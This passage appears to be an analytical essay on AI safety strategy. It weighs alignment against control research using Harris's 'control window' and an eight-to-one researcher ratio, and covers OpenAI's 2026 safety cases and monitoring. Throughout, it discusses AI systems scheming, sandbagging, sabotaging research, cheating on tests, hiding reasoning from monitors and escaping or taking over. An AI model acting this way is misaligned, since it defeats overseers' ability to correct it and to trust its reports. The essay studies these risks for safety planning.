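| Train without the special training | 120 | 100 | 120 |
| Add the training and use a smaller model | 105 | 100 | 110 |
| Add the training and keep the model the same size | 120 | 115 | 125 |

With the smaller model, developers get the same judgement from a weaker schemer, as long as the gain in judgement doesn't fully carry over to scheming. They also save time for testing. But if they train the largest model they can by a certain date, the training gives them a better schemer. The benefit therefore depends on developers choosing to stop early, and competition gives them a reason not to.

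Companies may also neglect this kind of training without outside help. Customers can't easily compare how well two systems would handle a problem that takes ten years, and the slow feedback that Lee described makes the training difficult. In a discussion of *AI 2040: Plan A*, the scenario that the roadmap accompanies, one of its writers agreed that making AI philosophically competent enough may be very difficult and may not happen by default.

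However, outsiders who publish tests and training material for conceptual reasoning would help reckless companies as well as responsible ones. The diagram post also assumes that larger models are more likely to scheme, which its author admits may be wrong. A larger model might learn from fewer examples, so people could prepare and grade each example more carefully.

### Reasoning that uncovers bad aims

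Readers of the diagram post raised a more basic objection. A system might have aims that conflict badly with people's without knowing it, because it is too muddled or short-sighted to work out what its aims imply. One reader argued that the chance of scheming then rises almost directly with conceptual reasoning, so developers should want as little of that reasoning as possible at any given level of ability. Another found the case for better reasoning compelling but was torn, partly because better reasoning would make AI agents more likely to think about their goals and discover that they were misaligned.

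Rogero had used nearly the same reasoning to argue that a good alignment researcher would come to understand its own motives. If he is right, any system that can do the work is also likely to discover any bad aims it has. A poor reasoner might be safer, but only while it stays confused. After a handoff, it would do the equivalent of decades of research, including on itself and its successors, and might become much less confused.

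To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a system has a 10% chance of having bad aims it hasn't recognised. A weak reasoner with such aims has a 10% chance of recognising them during testing, while a good reasoner has a 60% chance. Testers catch half of the systems that recognise their bad aims, and developers discard those. Every system that takes over the work after a handoff eventually recognises any bad aims it has.

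| Chance of each outcome | Weak reasoner | Good reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises bad aims and gets caught | 0.5% | 3% |
| Recognises bad aims and isn't caught | 0.5% | 3% |
| Has bad aims but is still unaware of them | 9% | 4% |
| Schemes if developers keep it on short, controlled tasks | 0.5% | 3% |
| Schemes at some point if developers hand over to it | 9.5% | 7% |

The weak reasoner is safer than the good one unless people hand over to it, in which case the good reasoner is safer. Readers who wanted to keep conceptual reasoning low therefore gave good advice for a system under control. Their advice could be dangerous for a company that planned to trust its systems later, because the company would learn less from testing about what those systems would become.

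The good reasoner has the advantage only if testers catch enough of the systems that discover bad aims. If they caught none, both kinds would carry the full 10% risk after a handoff, and the good reasoner would start scheming earlier. The advantage also depends on developers responding properly when they catch one. The roadmap warns that training a system not to repeat the behaviour that gave it away may partly teach it not to get caught. Greenblatt and Stastny want a system to keep its aims even after reflecting at length on itself and its situation, and developers can test that only on a system able to reflect.

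### What gradable tasks can show

Before any handoff, developers would have to use a system's results on work they can grade to judge how well it does work they can't. Greenblatt and Stastny propose tests for this but assume that the system isn't trying to deceive developers, since a schemer could pass any of the tests.

One way to test a system is to withhold answers that people already have. Some organisations have never published part of their theoretical research on AI safety, so a system can't have read it, and its developers could see whether it reaches the same findings or better ones. The roadmap suggests giving a system only what people knew in 2005 and asking it for ideas about AI strategy that look sensible in hindsight. It also suggests having a system design a rocket without test flights, which people then build to see whether it works.

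Another method measures how much harm weak grading does. Suppose developers train one copy of a model with graders who spend ten minutes on each answer, and another with graders who spend ten hours. Experts then spend weeks studying a sample of answers from both. If the first copy does nearly as well as the second, hasty grading did little damage, which gives some reason to hope that the model will also do well on questions that nobody can grade properly. If the first copy's answers look good after ten minutes but the experts find serious faults in them, the second copy may have similar faults that would take more than ten hours to find. Greenblatt and Stastny would like to plot performance against the quality of grading and the length of the task, though they expect the real results to be much messier.

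Length may be the easier gap to close. If developers planned to leave a system in charge for five months, they could first give it a one-month trial. At 50 times human speed, the system would do about four years' worth of human work in that month, and developers would have to assume only that it would continue to behave well for five times as long. But people might need years to check that much conceptual research. If they judge it quickly, they may reward a system for making the same mistakes they do.

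Forecasting looks like a useful test, because it takes judgement and forecasts can eventually be checked against events. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest leaving forecasting out of training and then measuring how well a system forecasts when given plenty of resources. A good result would suggest that the system can apply its abilities to an unfamiliar problem that calls for judgement. But several groups now train models directly on forecasting questions, and a good score from one of those models may show little more than skill at forecasting.

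Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research projects that come closer to the real task, since the agents had to choose a direction as well as pursue it. The agents were skilled at the parts that a program could check, but they did not show enough judgement. Anyone who graded only the code and the experiments would have rated them much higher than people who knew the subject did. This evidence comes from two projects, and newer models have since overtaken the ones used.

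## 2026: Dividing effort between control and alignment

Researchers have to choose what to work on before anyone knows how good the first dangerous systems will be at strategy. In 2026 Alec Harris argued on LessWrong that more of them should choose alignment. Harris recommended about eight people on alignment for every one on control, roughly twice the ratio at the time.

An earlier post, *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, gave nearly the opposite advice. It argued that people should move between the two fields until an extra researcher would reduce the chance of disaster equally in either. Its author guessed that this would happen when the post's readers were split about evenly between the fields, and told the alignment researchers among them that they had about a 45% chance of doing more good in control. Harris also compares what an extra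 researcher adds, but thinks control research will matter for only a short time.

### The control window

The *control window* is Harris's term for the range of ability in which a system could take over without control research, but not with it. If the aim of control is to get alignment research out of such a system, the value of control depends on how much of that research developers can get done while systems are in the window.

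Harris illustrates this with made-up "intelligence points". In the example, a misaligned system needs at least 200 points to take over if nobody has worked on control, and a few basic measures raise that threshold to 225. Those measures change the outcome only for systems between 200 and 225 points, because weaker systems would fail anyway and stronger ones would still succeed. An extra control researcher, who joins after others have thought of the basic measures, might raise the threshold only from 225 to 227.

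The amount of alignment research done in the window is roughly

*r* × *w* / *v*,

where *r* is the alignment research done each month, *w* is the width of the window in points and *v* is the number of points that AI gains each month. If AI gains 5 points a month, a 25-point window lasts five months. If AI then made all research 15 times faster, the window would last only ten days but contain just as much alignment research. On Greenblatt's guess that safety research would speed up only about 5 times in that case, it would contain a third as much.

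Harris therefore wants a window that is wide and that covers highly capable systems, since they do more useful research, but expects control to do badly on both counts. Like titotal, Harris thinks a takeover would require many skills that nobody has trained a system in, so any system able to manage it must already be very capable. Control would then start to make a difference only once systems are already hard to restrain, and raising the bar further would mean restraining even more capable ones. Harris also expects AI systems to be fairly good at the particular skills that defeat control.

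Alignment researchers struggle with training methods and data, not with an opponent trying to make them fail. Harris expects alignment to get harder as AI improves, but more slowly than control. Language models first learn to imitate human writing, and Harris thinks this leaves them fairly easy to align until a great deal of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, wears the effect away. In *Power-seeking agents will likely be developed*, Harris argues that reinforcement learning on long tasks will push models towards choosing actions by their consequences, and so towards seeking power. Alignment methods may therefore fail eventually too, but Harris expects control to fail first.

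This is a fairer comparison than asking whether each method would work on a superintelligence. Harris thinks people hold alignment to a higher standard than control because the alignment field began when researchers expected to have to solve the whole problem at once. Supporters of control need it to work only until AI can help with the next step, and alignment could serve the same limited purpose. One reader who had favoured control admitted applying this double standard.

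Harris also takes the worry about slop from *The Case Against AI Control Research*. Control may stop a misaligned system from scheming without getting its best work out of it, whereas an aligned system would do its best unprompted. One possible answer is to bargain, since people who can restrain a system have something to offer it in exchange for honest research, though they would still need a way to recognise that research as honest.

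A single scale of intelligence points does not distinguish engineering from strategy. Suppose a poor strategist needs 230 points to take over without control and 270 with it. The window is then 40 points wide, which is wider than in Harris's example, and it covers systems that are more useful for research. Both differences favour control. But if the system gets past restraints mainly through engineering, control might raise the threshold only from 230 to 235. Lee's good engineer could therefore have a wider window than a balanced system if escape takes planning, or a much narrower one if it takes technical skill.

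### How the estimate reaches eight to one

Harris starts from a rough count of technical AI safety researchers, made by adjusting an existing survey of the field.

| Who counts | All researchers | On control | On alignment | Alignment researchers for each control researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established organisations only | 750 | 40 | 180 | 4.5 |
| Independent researchers, fellows and university groups as well | 1,500 | 100 | 300 | 3 |

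Harris sums this up as 5% to 6% of researchers on control and 20% to 25% on alignment, or about four alignment researchers for each control researcher. Harris then bases the recommendation on two judgements. Harris thinks control work would do about a quarter as much good as alignment work if equal numbers of researchers worked on each. Harris also expects control to run out of good ideas about twice as fast, because there are fewer kinds of measure to explore.

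Harris doesn't set out the calculation in full, but a simple model gives the same answer. If the benefit of one more researcher falls in proportion to the number already in the field, the best ratio of alignment to control is

4 × 2 = 8.

Alignment now has about four researchers for every one in control. Control is therefore four times less crowded, but it fills up twice as fast, so an extra person there gets only a twofold advantage from the lack of crowding. This halves alignment's fourfold lead, so an extra alignment researcher still does twice as much good as an extra control researcher. At a ratio of eight to one, the two would do equal good.

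In this model, the best ratio depends on the 4 and the 2. Both are guesses, and Harris says the 2 comes from "vibes". If either figure were half as large, the best ratio would be four to one, and the field would already be close to it. If both were 1, the best ratio would be the even split that the earlier post recommended. The headcounts determine only how far the field has to move to reach the best ratio.

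The advice is also milder than "eight to one" suggests. Harris doesn't think the present ratio is a serious mistake, and would recruit the extra alignment researchers from fields other than control, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Established organisations have 40 people working on control, so a ratio of eight to one would mean 320 on alignment, 140 more than now. Those 140 would come from the 530 people who work on neither.

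### Where readers disagreed

One reader agreed that alignment should have more people than control, but thought the ratio should be three or four to one, which is close to the field's current ratio. The reader's main reason was that AI companies already want better-aligned models, partly because well-behaved models sell. Outsiders who work on alignment may therefore duplicate work the companies would have done anyway.

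Harris accepted this point and said the eight-to-one ratio was meant to include research inside the companies. Harris thought that if the companies did half the work at sixteen to one, outsiders would need about five to one to bring the overall ratio to eight to one. Researchers can't tell which ratio to follow unless they know how the companies divide their effort.

The ratios also leave out most safety researchers, which hides part of the disagreement. Shlegeris had said that control might deserve 20% of all safety research effort. For the 750 people at established organisations, that would mean 150 working on control, nearly four times as many as there are.

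Another objection was that Harris's window opens too late. Well before a system can take over, it may have long-term aims of its own and act on them. It could do poor work on purpose, sabotage alignment experiments or steer research toward its own aims. Using control to prevent this would make the next systems better aligned, even though the restrained system could never have taken over. On Harris's scale, control might begin to matter at 150 points instead of 200. The objection is strong because it doesn't require control to work on a highly capable system.

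Control also applies to models that misbehave without scheming. One reader imagined a model that cheats in 10% of difficult experiments that people struggle to supervise, and thought monitoring might reduce this to 2%. These percentages are guesses, but research agents have already attacked another company to cheat on a test. The reader preferred to divide effort at a ratio of two or three to one.

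The critic who suggested three or four to one thought Harris had also underestimated how much control can do. A misaligned system inside a company is most dangerous when it runs unobserved, and the critic thought developers could do quite a lot to prevent this. Such a system could plan for a long time and develop more coherent aims. This matters especially for a poor strategist. Herd had argued that more thought can make up for a lack of talent, and a system that can think in private has as much time as it needs. By denying it that time, control may preserve the weakness that makes it easier to restrain. Harris asked why unobserved running should be easier to prevent than other disasters. The critic answered that it wasn't, but that control in general looked powerful when systems have nowhere to think in secret and people examine suspicious actions.

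Readers also disagreed about whether progress is easier to judge in control or in alignment. One agreed with Redwood Research that it is easier in control. Harris replied that the real system might use a strategy unlike anything the testers tried, or that models and their surroundings might have changed since the tests. These are serious limits, but developers can repeat control tests when the danger is greatest, on the system they intend to use and in the setting where they will use it. Much of today's research would then be preparation for those tests.

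### Training as an opponent

Harris's strongest reason for preferring alignment is that alignment researchers don't face an intelligent opponent. One reader replied that they face gradient descent, the procedure that trains a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its score.

Suppose developers reward a model for honesty, as judged by a grader who spots most lies but not all. Training strengthens whatever earns the reward, including both telling the truth and telling lies the grader misses. It does this without intent, by trying an enormous number of small changes and keeping those that raise the score, so it tends to find any gap between the score and what developers wanted. The reader thought this process was harder to beat than a system that must work out for itself how to fool its overseers, and expected control to keep working long after alignment had stopped working.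 Harris had considered the comparison and thought it overstated.

Neither of them had measured how fast the two difficulties grow, but the argument applies directly to poor strategists. A system that plans badly is a weaker opponent for control measures, while gradient descent is as effective as before, because it never relied on the system's planning. Poor strategy therefore undermines part of Harris's case.

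Training pressure might also turn out to be manageable. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment made no further progress. If they are right, an extra alignment researcher adds less than Harris supposes, and so does an extra control researcher, since few systems would scheme. Optimism about alignment is therefore little help in deciding how to divide effort between the two.

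### Could restraint make AI systems hostile?

Harris also worried that control might make systems more likely to be misaligned. Developers partly shape a model by training it to play a character, usually a helpful assistant. One reader described how control could damage that character if researchers treat today's models as enemies and write about doing so. The next models would learn from that writing to associate the assistant with an enemy that people must contain. A model might then behave like that enemy and turn on people if it had the chance.

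If this argument is true, it is a reason to stop work on control altogether, whereas Harris's other arguments only concern how many people should do that work. Harris didn't find the argument convincing enough to justify stopping. If developers will restrain their models anyway, a few more researchers studying how to do so may hardly change what models read about themselves.

The critic who favoured three or four to one doubted the whole account. The critic argued that a model whose character changed so easily would be unreliable at ordinary work, so developers would have good reason to fix the problem, and most of its behaviour would come directly from training. But the critic thought models that keep learning while in use might be an exception, because they could drift. The critic also expected any resulting misalignment to be a crude imitation of villainy and not very dangerous. Harris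 disagreed, because a model might imitate a clever schemer, which would behave well until it could win. Harris allowed that some models might act so theatrically that they partly wanted to be caught.

Without abandoning control, developers can be honest with their models and explain that a precaution isn't an accusation, just as a bank isn't accusing its cashiers when it asks each of them to count the till in front of a colleague. They could also prefer restrictions that a well-meaning system would accept on reflection. Restraint can also discourage misbehaviour, as with Carlsmith's tempted employee, who was less likely to try to steal when audits were better.

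Risk is the chance that a system schemes multiplied by the chance that its scheme succeeds, so control backfires only if it raises the first by a larger factor than it lowers the second. In the earlier example, control cut a weak strategist's chance of success from 10% to 2%, a factor of five. If the system had a 20% chance of scheming to begin with, control would do harm only if that chance rose above 100%, which is impossible. Control cut the strong strategist's chance of success only from 60% to 40%, so a rise in its chance of scheming from 20% to just over 30% would outweigh the benefit. The worry about hostility is therefore much more serious for systems whose chance of success control does little to reduce.

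### Three capability profiles

The table compares three systems that are all good enough at engineering to do valuable research. Their overseers are assumed to plan about as well as capable managers and to have weaker AI systems to help.

| Profile | Is control likely to hold? | Marginal value of control | What alignment adds | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong engineer, poor strategist | Yes, unless technical skill is enough to escape | High if engineering makes the system dangerous, otherwise low | Less scheming, and safer successors if its research is sound | Great skill at hacking, or plans that improve sharply with more time to think |
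| Balanced, with both near the level of human experts | Probably, for a limited time | High while the system is inside the control window | Less scheming, and its best efforts at research that people can't fully check | AI progress so fast that the window yields little research |
| Strong strategist, well beyond its overseers | Probably not for long | Moderate at first, then close to nothing | Most of the protection | Signs that training produces only the appearance of good aims |

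The conclusion in the first row depends on whether technical skill alone would be enough for the system to escape, which no test of planning can determine.

In the third row, alignment offers most of the protection because control offers little. That doesn't make alignment likely to succeed. If training also fails, the remaining options are to delay building the system or not to build it at all.

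Developers may not know which row describes their system. Tests in 2026 place leading systems somewhere between the first two rows, with persuasion already beyond the level of human experts. A system can also move down the table from one version to the next. Control research for the first row may then be out of date within a year or two, while alignment research that reduces scheming in all three rows keeps some of its value. This reason for extra alignment work doesn't depend on Harris's guesses.

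### How developers combine the two

AI companies can work on both control and alignment, while individual researchers tend to choose between them. In April 2025 Google DeepMind described two lines of defence against misalignment: training that makes a model better aligned, and measures such as monitoring and limits on access in case the training fails.

OpenAI went further after the Hugging Face attack. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before a company continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, which are organised arguments, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use them. OpenAI calls this standard an "aspirational north star" and concedes that AI is hard to assess as rigorously as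 the systems in those industries, because new and complicated behaviour appears at each level of ability.

Each document would have to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring together. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the alignment part includes repairing training tasks that reward cheating. The guidelines also keep automatic graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions there. Alignment training could damage control in this case, because punishing a model for writing about cheating might seem to improve its aims while making its cheating harder to catch. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and don't cover a model's later use inside or outside the company.

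*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI plans to test the documents. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert. These rules help with the difficulty Leike raised, since a critic may notice an ability that the first testers failed to draw out. But the critic and the reviewers all work for OpenAI, which wants to finish the training.

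By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI relied most on isolation and monitoring during training, when it was least sure of a model's aims, and trained its frontier models without live internet access. Alignment became more important as a model gained access to more of the outside world. The company wrote that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" and that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

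Relying mainly on control at first and more on alignment later makes practical sense. A model can learn to program in a sealed system, but it needs outside access to answer a customer's email. As a company gives a model more useful work, it has to remove some of the restrictions that made the model safe, so safety depends more on the model's aims. Control therefore interferes least with useful work early on, and the need for alignment grows with the value of the work. This order also suits a model whose strategic ability is unknown, since the company can look for signs of planning before it grants more access.

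Monitoring connects the two approaches, and it may be getting harder. Overseers learn a lot from a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before acting. In October three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed published an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. It mentions that one of them, Tomek Korbak, had investigated why the reasoning of models in Astra's class had become harder to monitor. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that OpenAI said it had dismissed the three for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. OpenAI agreed with them that keeping models easy to monitor would take a commitment from the whole industry.

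A loss of this kind weakens alignment research as well as control. Apollo Research, one of four outside groups that signed agreements with OpenAI on 16 November, is studying whether the company's models could secretly work against it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will assess:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
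2. Demanding tests do not lead models to attempt subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
4. People would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The first three claims are mostly about whether a model schemes, and the fourth is about whether people would catch it. But the second and third depend heavily on the fourth. If overseers would notice nine in ten attempts at scheming, seeing none is good evidence that there were few or none, but it means very little if they would notice only one in ten. A model's ability to hide its reasoning can therefore weaken the evidence that it has good character.

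Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but it can't ask them to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

On 1 December InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported a proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it went far beyond what people can understand. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, had made the related argument that alignment is necessary but not sufficient for present-day agents, because an agent with generally good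 aims may still fail to stop when told to midway through a long task.

Under the OpenAI proposal, companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before their models passed an agreed level of ability, and could raise the limits as safety methods improved. The test for passing the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor the models, since OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as ability grows. The proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits.

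OpenAI favours measuring ability by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Lower is better, and a model that gives every correct next word a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also can't separate engineering ability from strategic ability. Two models with the same perplexity might plan very differently, so a limit based mainly on that figure could apply equally to Lee's good engineer and a far more dangerous strategist.
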